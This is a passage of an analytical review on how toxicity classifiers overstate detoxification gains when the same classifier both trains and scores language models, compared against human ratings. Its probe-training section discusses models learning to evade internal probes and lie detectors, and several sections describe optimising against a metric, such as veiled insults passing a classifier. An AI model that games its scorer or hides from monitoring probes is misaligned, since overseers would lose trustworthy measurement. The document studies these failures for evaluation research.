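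Filtering also raised the loss more for text about some groups than others. The unmodified model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss was higher for sentences about women than for sentences about men. Among the ethnic groups compared, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unmodified model had predicted best.

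The output filter seemed much fairer by this measure, since the loss rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for every group. However, Welbl and colleagues prove that loss can miss severe bias in such a filter. Suppose a filter keeps drawing texts until it accepts one, and always accepts a text with probability at least $\epsilon$. For a document of $n$ tokens, the filter can raise the loss per token by no more than

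$$\frac{-\ln\epsilon}{n}.$$

If a filter accepted texts mentioning female actors only once in 100 million attempts, users would almost never see such a text, yet the loss on a 100-token text about a female actor would rise by at most 0.18. A small rise in loss for one group therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large rise is evidence of it.

More recently, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found little difference between groups when Perspective filtered web text. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, they applied seven filters to web text that named real people and counted the sentences each one removed. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% for each of the four groups (Western men, Western women, and men and women of post-colonial origin). A list of banned words removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. The makers of C4 had used the same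 list, so even the unmodified model that Welbl and colleagues tested had learned from text with this bias.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted names of people, not identity words or dialect. Their cut-off was also presumably far more lenient than 0.05, because Perspective removed so few sentences. Welbl and colleagues note that content moderators would normally use a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9, and that Jigsaw had optimised its bias reduction for higher scores. A threshold of 0.05 also removes documents that Perspective rates as unlikely to be toxic, so the strict filtering may have caused some of the uneven damage.

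## Other studies that compared classifiers with people

In the 2021 DeepMind study, human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, and in the smaller check by Dong and colleagues, people found a slightly larger improvement than the automatic judge measured. Most other papers that compared classifier scores with human judgements asked people which of two texts was less toxic, so the size of the true gain is hard to work out.

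### DExperts and a ten-point margin

Liu and colleagues tested DExperts, which steers GPT-2 with an expert and an anti-expert model, on 10,000 non-toxic prompts. Toxicity probability, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.520 to 0.128. They then asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare continuations from DExperts with those of four other models. They used 120 prompts and two continuations per model, which gave 240 pairs for each of the four comparisons, and three workers judged each pair. The workers rated DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 "10% more often than the other way around", which most likely means a margin of ten percentage points.

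A fourfold fall by the classifier and a ten-point margin among people may look like a large overstatement. But toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw one randomly drawn continuation from each model. If a model's outputs are independent and all prompts are equally provocative, a toxicity probability of $T$ corresponds to a rate per output of

$$p=1-(1-T)^{1/25}.$$

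This gives 2.9% for GPT-2 and 0.55% for DExperts. In 240 random pairs, Perspective would therefore flag only the GPT-2 text about seven times, only the DExperts text about once, and both or neither in the other 232. Its margin in favour of DExperts would be 2.3 percentage points, compared with ten for the workers.

The workers probably noticed differences too small to move a text across the 0.5 threshold, because people can pick the less rude of two texts even when both are harmless. The workers may also have found toxic text that Perspective missed, and some of the margin may be due to chance.

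Prompts differ in how often they lead to flagged text, so 2.9% and 0.55% are minimum average rates. Suppose one prompt in ten makes GPT-2 write flagged text 30% of the time. The other nine then need a rate of only 2.5% for the same toxicity probability of 0.520, and the average over all prompts is 5.2%. In the most extreme case, 52% of prompts would always produce flagged text and the rest never would, so the average would be 52%. The published metric therefore doesn't determine the measured gain per output, let alone the true gain.

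The workers' margin doesn't determine the true gain either. If people found 12% of GPT-2's texts and 2% of DExperts' texts toxic, the margin would be ten points and the gain sixfold, but if the figures were 30% and 20%, the same margin would mean a gain of only 1.5-fold. The DExperts results are good evidence that people noticed an improvement, but they can't show whether Perspective exaggerated it. Scoring the same 240 pairs with Perspective would have allowed a direct comparison with the workers' judgments.

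### Quark, with Perspective as the reward

DExperts did not learn from Perspective's scores. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used Perspective as both the reward and the metric, so their method is a much better test of reuse. Quark is a form of reinforcement learning that works in rounds:

1. The model writes continuations of training prompts, and Perspective scores them.
2. Quark sorts all the continuations collected so far into five equal groups by score, and gives each group its own label.
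3. The model trains on the continuations with the group's label in front of each prompt, so it learns what text in each group looks like. A penalty keeps it close to the original model.
4. In the next round, the model writes with the label of the least toxic group in front of the prompt. Users later get text written with that label too.

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, the second-largest version of GPT-2, on 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They tested it on the same 10,000 non-toxic prompts as DExperts and on WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for fiction. The trained model's toxicity probability was 0.035 on the DExperts prompts and 0.018 on WritingPrompts.

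In the human comparison, three raters judged each pair of continuations. In the table, "21 to 7" means raters found Quark's text less toxic in 21% of cases and the other model's text less toxic in 7%. The remaining 72% were presumably ties.

| Compared with | Toxicity probability, web prompts | Raters, web prompts | Toxicity probability, fiction prompts | Raters, fiction prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
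| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 21 to 7 | 0.610 | 18 to 6 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 20 to 8 | 0.590 | 25 to 8 |
| Domain-adaptive pretraining | 0.360 | 12 to 12 | 0.363 | 16 to 10 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15 to 6 | 0.050 | 16 to 11 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14 to 10 | 0.156 | 16 to 7 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 12 to 12 | 0.048 | 15 to 8 |

Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every other method on both sets of prompts, but their figures show ties with domain-adaptive pretraining and PPO on the web prompts. The tie with PPO is unsurprising, because PPO also used Perspective as its reward and reached nearly the same score.

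The tie with domain-adaptive pretraining looks more suspicious, but it may well be due to chance. With the same conversion as before, Perspective would flag about 1.8% of that model's outputs and 0.14% of Quark's, a 12-fold difference that the raters did not detect. That difference is only 1.6 percentage points, though, and the raters' margin has a standard error of about 3.5 points if each comparison rests on 200 pairs with one verdict per pair. On the fiction prompts, where Perspective's scores for the two models were about as far apart, the raters preferred Quark by six points.

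Raters clearly preferred Quark to the original GPT-2, by 21% to 7% on the web prompts, but the size of the gain is again uncertain. If raters expressed a preference only when exactly one of the two texts was toxic, and toxicity in one text was independent of toxicity in the other, then 23% of GPT-2's texts were toxic and 9% of Quark's, a 2.5-fold gain. Perspective's figures imply a 20-fold gain. But if the 7% who preferred GPT-2 were choosing arbitrarily between two harmless texts, Quark may have produced hardly any toxic text, and the true gain could be as large as Perspective's or larger. Many of the choices were probably arbitrary, since 23% would be a very high rate of toxic text after non-toxic prompts.

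Some of the fall in toxicity probability from GPT-2's 0.520 to 0.035 may also come from an update to Perspective between the two measurements. The 0.520 comes from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, while Lu and colleagues sent their texts to Perspective between January and May 2022. This problem doesn't affect the PPO result, because Lu and colleagues ran PPO themselves. It probably doesn't affect the fiction results either, since Liu and colleagues seem to have tested toxicity only on web prompts.

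Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their models inherit Perspective's biases and say they ran the human evaluation to confirm that the model really was less toxic. They report agreement between raters only for a separate experiment on repetitive text, where Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.35 to 0.45. If raters agreed no better about toxicity, many of their preferences would be close to guesses.

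Lu and colleagues also trained a variant on only the least toxic of the five groups. Its toxicity probability on validation prompts, as scored by Perspective, fell from 0.035 to 0.014, the lowest of any version. But the number of distinct two-word sequences, relative to the length of the text, also fell from 0.79 to 0.43, and the text was harder for a larger GPT-2 to predict. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the highest-reward texts.

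### Sentiment as a parallel case

Pairs of random outputs are uninformative about toxicity mainly because toxic text is rare. Lu and colleagues also used the same method to control sentiment, and neither positive nor negative text is rare. They trained GPT-2 to continue positive prompts negatively and negative prompts positively. They used a sentiment classifier from Hugging Face as both reward and metric, so the design was circular, as in the toxicity experiment.

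On positive prompts, the classifier called 72.5% of Quark's continuations negative, compared with 1% of GPT-2's. If the raters had agreed with the classifier about every text, they would have found Quark's text more negative in about 72% of pairs and GPT-2's in almost none. They actually found Quark's more negative in 47% of pairs and GPT-2's in 14%, a margin of 33 points instead of about 72.

On negative prompts, the classifier labeled 47% of Quark's continuations positive and none of GPT-2's. The raters' margin was larger, at 58 to 4. So with Quark trained against the classifier that scored it, the classifier appeared to overstate the gain in one direction but not in the other.

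Even the shortfall on positive prompts may have another cause. Liu and colleagues had workers judge DExperts on the same task. The classifier labeled 64% of DExperts' continuations of positive prompts as negative, and workers rated DExperts more negative than GPT-2 and three other methods in 62% to 78% of comparisons. This seems to suggest that people's judgments match the classifier's scores when a method isn't trained on those scores. However, Lu and colleagues' raters preferred Quark to DExperts by 37 to 29 when they compared the two directly. The raters in the two studies may simply have differed in how readily they declared a tie.

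### NVIDIA's nineteen models

Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, asked people to rate single texts instead of pairs. They studied models with between 126 million and 530 billion parameters. Most of the detoxified versions came from two methods that continue a model's training on text filtered by Perspective, which also scored the results. Domain-adaptive pretraining uses the least toxic web documents. SGEAT uses text the model wrote itself, keeping only the half that Perspective scored as less toxic.

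They also tested a version of DExperts that depended more on Perspective than the original did, because its expert was the model trained on the documents Perspective had rated least toxic.

For the human evaluation, each of 19 models generated 25 continuations for each of 300 prompts, and the researchers kept the continuation of each prompt that Perspective scored as most toxic. Five annotators rated each of these 5,700 texts. The researchers counted "toxic" and "very toxic" ratings as 1 and "not toxic" ratings as 0, and discarded "not sure" ratings. Across the 19 models, the average human rating and the average Perspective score had a correlation of 0.9661.

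That is a very high correlation, but it doesn't show that the two gains were the same size. If the classifier's gain were always twice the true gain, the correlation would still be 1. The averages are more informative, and the table gives them for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, with the fall from the unmodified version in brackets.

| Version | Average highest Perspective score | Average human rating |
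|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Domain-adaptive pretraining | 0.47 (−18%) | 0.38 (−14%) |
| SGEAT | 0.43 (−25%) | 0.36 (−18%) |
| DExperts | 0.31 (−46%) | 0.28 (−36%) |
| SGEAT and DExperts | 0.27 (−53%) | 0.25 (−43%) |

Human ratings showed a smaller improvement than Perspective scores in every row. The same is true of all 14 detoxified versions in the study, where toxicity fell by an average of 25% in Perspective scores and 17.5% in human ratings. For the 530-billion-parameter model after domain-adaptive pretraining, the falls were 12% and 5%.

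This is the clearest sign in these studies that the measured gain was larger than the true gain, though the difference is modest. Each human average is based on 300 texts, so its standard error is probably about 0.02, and a single row is weak evidence. The 14 comparisons also share five unmodified models, so they aren't independent. Still, all 14 would be unlikely to differ in the same direction by chance.

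The two columns measure slightly different things. Perspective's column averages scores, which are not shares of toxic text, while the human column averages the share of annotators who called a text toxic. The texts probably differ too. The annotators read continuations of up to 100 tokens, while the full benchmark used continuations of at most 20. Perspective's column appears to come from the full benchmark, because its averages match the benchmark's to two decimal places in all 19 cases, and a separate sample of 300 prompts would be unlikely to match every figure so closely.

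Perspective picked the texts that the annotators rated, which could have hidden part of the gap. An insult that Perspective scored as harmless would rarely have reached them, so if detoxification had replaced open abuse with veiled abuse, they would mostly have missed the change. They would instead have seen the detoxified models' highest-scoring texts, which in the DeepMind study were often harmless. Both effects would lower the annotators' toxicity ratings for the detoxified models, so the true gain may be smaller than those ratings suggest.

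Wang and colleagues therefore give good evidence that open abuse became rarer, and much weaker evidence about any blind spot.

### When Perspective chose the output

Wang and colleagues also tried best-of-4 filtering with Perspective on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, accepting the first non-toxic attempt. Toxicity probability fell from 51% to 28% on non-toxic prompts and from 90% to 78% on toxic prompts.

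These falls are surprisingly small for a filter and metric that share a classifier. In the DeepMind study, filtering with a separate BERT classifier lowered Perspective's figure on non-toxic prompts from 0.44 to 0.05. The NVIDIA filter should have done much better, assuming it accepted only texts below the usual threshold of 0.5. If each attempt had the same chance of reaching 0.5 on every prompt, about 2.8%, all four attempts would reach it less than once in a million continuations.

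Some prompts are more provocative than others, which can explain some of the difference, as it did in the arithmetic. But even with the most favourable mix of prompts, Perspective would have to flag at least 17% of the unfiltered continuations for the toxicity probability to be 28% after filtering. That 17% is a high rate for non-toxic prompts. The prompts may have been that provocative, or the filter may not have worked quite as the paper describes.

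No people rated the filtered texts, so this experiment doesn't measure the true gain. It does show that filtering with the scorer doesn't guarantee a huge measured gain. Wang and colleagues attribute the filter's weakness to toxic prompts, which rarely lead to a non-toxic continuation.

### Training text chosen by people or by Perspective

Both papers on domain-adaptive training include a comparison that is more directly relevant to using one classifier for both training and scoring. One model was trained on text that people had labelled as harmless and another on text that Perspective had scored as harmless, and both models were then scored with Perspective.

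When Wang and colleagues trained a model on Jigsaw's Kaggle comments that people had labelled non-toxic, its toxicity probability over all prompts rose slightly, from 59% to 61%. When they trained it on web documents filtered by Perspective instead, the probability fell to 43%. Liu and colleagues found a weaker version of the same pattern when they used the DExperts expert on its own. Its toxicity probability was 0.464, compared with 0.520 for GPT-2 and 0.360 for a model trained on the 2% of web documents that Perspective scored as least toxic.

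One would expect this if training on a classifier's choices gives an advantage on that classifier's test. However, the texts also differ in source and in how strictly they were filtered. The human-labelled texts are online comments, often from arguments, while the web documents come from the same kind of source as the prompts. The web filter was also far stricter, since almost any page without strong language could still miss the cleanest 2%, whereas a comment only had to avoid being called toxic.

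Wang and colleagues suggest that the Jigsaw comments failed because they were more toxic on average than SGEAT's training text, with mean Perspective scores of 0.17 and 0.05 respectively. But people had already judged the comments non-toxic. Their labels may have missed some toxicity, or Perspective may give blunt but harmless comments higher scores than encyclopedic prose. In the second case, Perspective would rate a model that learned to write such comments as more toxic than a reader would.

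Human ratings of the two models would help to settle this. If people found the model trained on human-labelled comments about as harmless as the one trained on Perspective's choices, Perspective's more favourable scoring of the latter would largely reflect the classifier's own biases. Neither paper had people rate the model trained on human-labelled comments, so the difference between 61% and 43% is suggestive at best.

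### Systems that rewrite toxic sentences

Researchers also use "text detoxification" for the narrower task of rewriting a toxic sentence to remove the insult but keep the meaning. For example, "This idiot can't drive" might become "This person can't drive". Evaluation is easier because nearly every input is toxic and people can compare a rewrite with its original, but also harder because a harmless rewrite may have lost the meaning.

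A widely used score for this task multiplies three numbers for each rewrite and averages the products. As Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, describe it, the score for $n$ rewrites is

$$J=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{STA}_i\cdot\text{SIM}_i\cdot\text{chrF}_i.$$

STA is the probability a toxicity classifier assigns to the rewrite being neutral. SIM measures how close the rewrite is in meaning to the original. ChrF counts short sequences of characters that the rewrite shares with a human-written version, and serves as a proxy for fluency.

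Because the factors multiply, a percentage error in any one of them changes $J$ by the same percentage. Suppose a developer generates several rewrites of each text and submits the one the scoring classifier rates most neutral, raising the average STA from 0.80 to 0.96 while the other two factors stay the same. $J$ rises by 20%, even if a reader would find the new rewrites no less toxic. That could change the ranking in a close competition.

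Protasov and colleagues compared automatic metrics with human judgements on the outputs of 20 rewriting systems in nine languages. The data contain 100 toxic sentences per language and 16,600 pairs of an original and a rewrite. Native speakers said which text in each pair was more toxic, or that neither was. They saw the two texts in random order so that they would not assume the second was the cleaner one. They also judged fluency and whether the rewrite kept the original meaning.

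According to Protasov and colleagues, earlier work often found that automatic metrics correlate poorly with human judgement. They found the same for fluency, where chrF had almost no correlation with human ratings in Arabic, German, Chinese, English and Ukrainian. chrF penalises a rewrite for using different words from the reference, even when the rewrite is good. So a system's $J$ could differ from human judgement even if its toxicity classifier were perfect, and a gap in overall rank doesn't by itself show that the classifier is at fault.

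They object to STA because it depends heavily on one classifier's biases and calibration, ignores how toxic the original was, and doesn't use the human-written version. Their replacement compares the classifier's neutral probability for the original, the rewrite and the human-written version. A rewrite that the classifier rates as more toxic than the original gets 0, and one that it rates as at least as neutral as the human-written version gets 1.

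Suppose the classifier gives an original text a neutral probability of 0.05 and the human rewrite 0.90. Model rewrites at 0.92 and 0.99 then both get the maximum score. A model therefore gains nothing by pushing the classifier's score above the human level, which is a sensible limit on optimisation against the metric. The metric also becomes less sensitive to a classifier that rates every text in a language as more toxic than it is.

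It does not remove the classifier's blind spots. If a system turns an open insult into a veiled one that the classifier scores at 0.95, the rewrite still gets the full score, because all three probabilities come from the same classifier. The human annotators could catch the problem only if they found the veiled insult at least as toxic as the original. A rewrite can also be less toxic than its original and still be insulting, so judging which of the two is more toxic doesn't show that the rewrite is harmless.

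These data could still be more useful than the studies of continuations for testing the effect of reuse, because people and classifiers judged the same texts. An analyst would need to know which of the 20 systems had used the scoring classifier during training or to select rewrites. If the classifier ranked those systems higher than people did, but did not do so for the others, that would be direct evidence of an advantage from reuse. A low correlation across all systems would not be enough, because errors that affect every system alike could also cause it.

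A score for a single property can reward a system that does no rewriting. In *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) built systems that reverse the sentiment of reviews. One of them, RetrieveOnly, looks up an existing review with the desired sentiment and similar content and returns it unchanged. On Yelp reviews, raters gave RetrieveOnly the highest score of any system for matching the desired sentiment, 4.2 out of 5, but only 2.7 for preserving content. The best system overall scored 4.0 for sentiment and 3.7 for content, and succeeded on 29% of inputs, compared with 25% for RetrieveOnly.

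The raters were right about the sentiment, so this is not a case of classifier error. A detoxification system that answered every insult with an unrelated polite sentence would also correctly receive a perfect toxicity score.

Li and colleagues also compared the words their method marks as signs of sentiment with the words people changed when they rewrote the same reviews. The method picks phrases that occur much more often in reviews of one sentiment than the other, much as a simple word-based classifier would. People changed 72% of the marked words in Yelp reviews but 54% in Amazon reviews. In a sample of Yelp cases that Li and colleagues checked, most of the marked words that people kept did concern sentiment, but a change nearby had reversed their meaning, as when "don't like" became "like". Perspective similarly has trouble with "you are not an idiot", where adding "not" reverses the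 meaning.

People are also an imperfect standard for this task. Raters accepted 75% of other people's rewrites for Yelp but only 44% for Amazon, so some disagreement between a classifier and the raters is to be expected on Amazon.

### How comparable the results are

The table lists the main comparisons. Only the NVIDIA study had people rate individual texts from models before and after detoxification, and its figures suggest that the classifier modestly overstated the gain. The other measured gains may be overstated too, but the human results aren't in a form that lets us check.

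| Study and comparison | Link between training and scoring | Measured result | Human result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: DExperts and GPT-2 | Perhaps the same labelled comments | Toxicity probability 0.520 → 0.128 | DExperts less toxic by a margin of about 10 points | No, worst of 25 against random pairs |
| Lu and colleagues: Quark and GPT-2, toxicity | Perspective is reward and scorer | Toxicity probability 0.520 → 0.035 | Quark less toxic by 21 to 7 | No, for the same reason, and Perspective may have changed |
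| Lu and colleagues: Quark and GPT-2, negative sentiment | One sentiment classifier is reward and scorer | Negative continuations 1% → 72.5% | Quark more negative by 47 to 14 | Roughly, but not about toxicity |
| Wang and colleagues: SGEAT, 1.3 billion parameters | Perspective filters training text and scores | Average highest score down 25% | Average rating down 18% | Largely, though Perspective chose the rated texts |
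| Wang and colleagues: DExperts, 1.3 billion parameters | The expert learned from text filtered by Perspective | Average highest score down 46% | Average rating down 36% | Largely, with the same reservation |
| Protasov and colleagues: 20 rewriting systems | Depends on the system | Probability that a rewrite is neutral | Which of original and rewrite is more toxic | Yes, the same texts, but reuse needs a separate analysis |

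## Scoring with an instrument kept out of training

A developer can avoid this reuse by scoring the model with a held-out instrument, meaning a classifier, judge or test that had no part in shaping the model. Choosing between versions of a model counts as shaping it. If a developer trains a model without Detoxify but saves ten versions and releases the one Detoxify scores as least toxic, Detoxify is no longer held out, though its influence is limited to the choice among ten. Scoring that version with Detoxify on new prompts removes the part of its advantage that came from luck, but not the part that came from insults Detoxify misses, because the version will write those on new prompts too.

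### What has to differ

Separate weights and separate training labels each remove one source of error that the scoring instrument could share with the training classifier. Choosing a definition is harder, because two instruments with the same definition share its omissions, but a disagreement between instruments with different definitions may only mean that they measure different things, such as toxicity and political incivility. A developer could test the claimed gain with one instrument that uses the original definition, look for other harms with a second that uses a wider definition, and report the two results separately.

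The two instruments should also take different inputs. If both classifiers receive only the continuation, both will miss insults that depend on the prompt. Some errors depend on the language of the text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

An instrument can differ in all of these ways and still be useless, like the Danish classifier that apparently scored English text. So the developer also has to check that the instrument is accurate on the kind of text the model writes.

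### Testing for shared errors

How two classifiers were built can only suggest whether they make the same mistakes. To measure how often they do, a developer needs outputs that people have labelled toxic or harmless and that both classifiers have scored. The developer then counts, separately for the toxic and harmless outputs, how often both classifiers are wrong about the same text.

Suppose people label 1,000 outputs and find 100 toxic. Both classifiers have the same error rates as the hypothetical classifier described earlier, so each misses 20 toxic outputs and flags 45 harmless ones.

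| Mistake | Expected if errors are independent | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss a toxic output | 4 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Both flag a harmless output | about 2 of 900 | 24 of 900 |

The scoring classifier catches 8 of the 20 toxic outputs that the training classifier missed, or 40%, while its sensitivity over all toxic outputs is 80%. The 40% is more useful because the toxic text that remains after training or filtering against the training classifier is mostly text which that classifier misses.

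This figure also takes many human labels to estimate. After 1,000 labels it rests on only 20 texts, so the true value could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Provocative prompts yield more missed toxicity per label, but the result may not hold for ordinary prompts. Some apparent shared errors will be mistakes in the human labels, which make both classifiers look wrong when they are right. The developer should repeat the test on the detoxified model's outputs, since training can change the error rates.

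Overall agreement with people is a poor substitute for this test. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared automatic labels with crowd workers' labels on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Among comments the crowd judged harmless, the language model Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a form of it, such as "your", and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

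This error distorts any comparison between two sets of texts that differ in how often they use the word "you". In Yue and Vance's data, replies deep in a thread address someone more often than opening comments do. Haiku's labels therefore showed toxicity rising by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed it falling by 0.12. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates more than doubled the false rise. In one comparison, a version of Haiku that rated comments from 0 to 100 agreed better with the crowd than Google's Gemma did (a kappa of 0.31 against 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Its ratings still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed it falling, as the crowd's labels did.

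Yue and Vance exposed the error with a placebo test, which uses only texts that people call harmless. If a labeller's flags vary with some feature of those texts, the variation can't come from toxicity as people judge it. A developer could run the same test on a detoxified model, using features that training may have changed, such as swearing, dialect, identity terms or the word "you". If both classifiers flag harmless text more often when a feature is present, and detoxification has made that feature rarer, both will show a gain that people wouldn't find.

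### UniDetox under two classifiers

In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) scored the same detoxification method with both Detoxify and Perspective. They first trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech. They then used the original model to generate 640 short texts, favouring words to which it assigned a higher probability than the toxic copy did. The texts read like ordinary news and blog posts, and they fine-tuned several other models on them.

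The researchers used Detoxify only to choose how long to train, not to provide rewards or filter text. They made that choice with GPT-2 XL and applied it unchanged to the larger models. They did not use Perspective to make it. The table gives the toxicity probability on prompts about social groups that the hate-speech examples also covered.

| Model | By Detoxify | By Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.13 |
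| Falcon-7B | 0.60 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.17 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.58 → 0.29 | 0.42 → 0.14 |

The two classifiers give similar falls in percentage points, 50 and 55 for OPT and almost identical figures for the other two models. The proportional gain is larger on Perspective for all three models, for example 5.2-fold against 2.8-fold on Detoxify for OPT. These results show no sign that Detoxify exaggerated the gain, but there was little reason to expect it to, because choosing the number of training steps on a different model is very weak optimisation.

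The second classifier made more difference in a comparison between rival methods, where it reversed their ranking. LM-Steer shifts a model's word representations away from a direction learned from toxic text. On LLaMA2-7B, it lowered toxicity probability from 0.58 to 0.47 as measured by Detoxify, compared with 0.45 for DExperts. As measured by Perspective, it lowered toxicity probability from 0.42 to 0.19, compared with 0.26 for DExperts. The researchers tuned both methods using Detoxify's scores, so it isn't obvious which ranking to believe.

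Agreement between Detoxify and Perspective is also weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated instruments would be, because Detoxify was trained on data from public competitions run by Jigsaw, which developed Perspective. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a collection of veiled hostility towards social groups, which Perspective often misses. Nobody reports human ratings of the outputs.

Toxicity probability could also overstate the gain even if both classifiers were right about every text, because a loss of variety can lower it whichever classifier does the scoring. After training, the number of distinct three-word sequences across OPT's 25 continuations, relative to their length, fell from 0.44 to 0.30. For one prompt, the detoxified GPT-2 XL and OPT produced the same continuation, beginning "That is the sentiment behind a new study released Wednesday". To rule this effect out, a developer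 can also report the share of all continuations that the classifier flags.

### Training against a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden representation instead of its text. A linear probe computes

$$p(\text{toxic})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

where $h$ is the representation and the probe learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. Researchers hope that probes can detect behaviour such as deception, which may leave no trace in the text. The worry is that a model trained against a probe will learn to hide from it.

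Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this with toxicity because it is also easy to detect in the output. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model that had not yet been trained to behave well, and asked it to respond to toxic comments from Civil Comments. A RoBERTa classifier from the Detoxify project labelled each response, with a threshold of 0.5. They trained each probe on 500 responses, using the model's representation at one layer, averaged over the response.

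In the first experiment the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. A probe picked the least toxic response as the preferred one, $y^+$, and the most toxic as the rejected one, $y^-$. The researchers trained on 70% of these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right).$$

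Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities under the new and the original model, $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the probe, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. For comparison, other runs chose the pairs using the average output of ten probes or the RoBERTa classifier.

Afterwards the researchers checked three sets of probes. They had used the training probes to pick the pairs. The two held-out probes had been trained on other responses and were not used in training the model. The two retrained probes were trained from scratch on the finished model. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each set, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance.

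| What picked the pairs | Toxic responses | Training probes | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of responses were toxic. All three runs lowered that rate, and the differences between them are within the noise of a test with 100 prompts. The probes unexpectedly kept working on the models trained against probes, and they worked worst on the model trained against the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads, because it has to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones.

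The drop in AUC to 0.770 could mean that the probes got worse or that the labels did. The AUC measures agreement with the RoBERTa classifier's labels, and in the first row that classifier had also guided the training. If the model had learned to write insults that the classifier labels as non-toxic, a probe that correctly detected them would get a lower AUC. Distinguishing the two explanations would require human labels. The drop could also be partly chance. If the AUC comes from the same 100 prompts, it is based on 11 toxic responses and has a standard error of nearly 0.1.

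AUC also doesn't detect when scores fall but keep their order, which can make detoxification look more effective than it is. Suppose toxic responses score 0.9 and harmless ones 0.3 before training, and 0.4 and 0.1 afterwards. The AUC is 1 both times, but a developer who counts scores above 0.5 will find no toxic responses after training. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in their second experiment, where the probe scores fell but their order stayed much the same. A high AUC therefore shows that a probe can still find toxic text, but someone may need to reset its threshold to get an accurate count.

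The second experiment used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example texts. The examples were toxic comments, and the aim was to learn from them without becoming more toxic. The training loss was

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LM}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}(h),$$

the usual prediction loss plus a penalty when the probe read the representation as toxic. Training could now push the representation directly in whatever direction lowered the probe's score. The probe helped very little. Toxic responses rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it, a difference that 100 prompts can't distinguish from zero. The AUC of a single training probe was 0.942, compared with 0.974 when there was no penalty, so the model may have learned to evade it slightly. Held-out probes stayed at about 0.945 and retrained ones reached 0.957 or more.

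Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining a probe is usually enough and that large sets of probes are unnecessary. That is a fair reading of the supervised experiment, but after DPO the retrained probes did no better than the held-out ones. The held-out probes were also only partly independent of the training probes. They had their own weights and their own 500 examples, but used the same layer, method and labelling classifier. If that classifier misses some kinds of toxicity, a probe retrained on its labels will miss them too.

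The study used one small model, with one run per condition. The researchers say they can't tell whether the model stopped forming toxic content internally or only stopped writing it. Other work they cite is less reassuring. Gupta and Jenner found that models trained by reinforcement learning could evade linear probes, though not some more complex ones, and Cundy and Gleave found that training against a lie detector produced honesty or evasion depending on the set-up.

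### When the instrument changes

Even a classifier kept out of training can give misleading comparisons if its owner retrains it between two measurements. Suppose a 2021 paper reports an expected maximum toxicity of 0.50 for a baseline model, and by 2023 a retrained version of Perspective would score the same texts at 0.40. A team that copies the 0.50 from the paper and scores its own model in 2023 will report a 20% improvement even if its model writes exactly what the baseline wrote.

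Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, showed how large such shifts can be by rescoring old texts with Perspective. The original scores for the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts dated from 2020. In February 2023, about 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and only 232 had moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% drop in the number of toxic prompts, though the counts in its table, 21,744 and 11,676, give 46%. Many of the prompts that became non-toxic contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", so some of the change was probably an improvement in Perspective, but scores from before and after it still aren't comparable.

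They also rescored the outputs of the 37 models on HELM, a benchmark that adds models over time and keeps the old scores. HELM had been running for less than six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, but 24 changed rank, so at least 11 changed rank only because other models' scores changed. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. Its share of toxic outputs fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, a relative drop of 16%, although the texts were the same.

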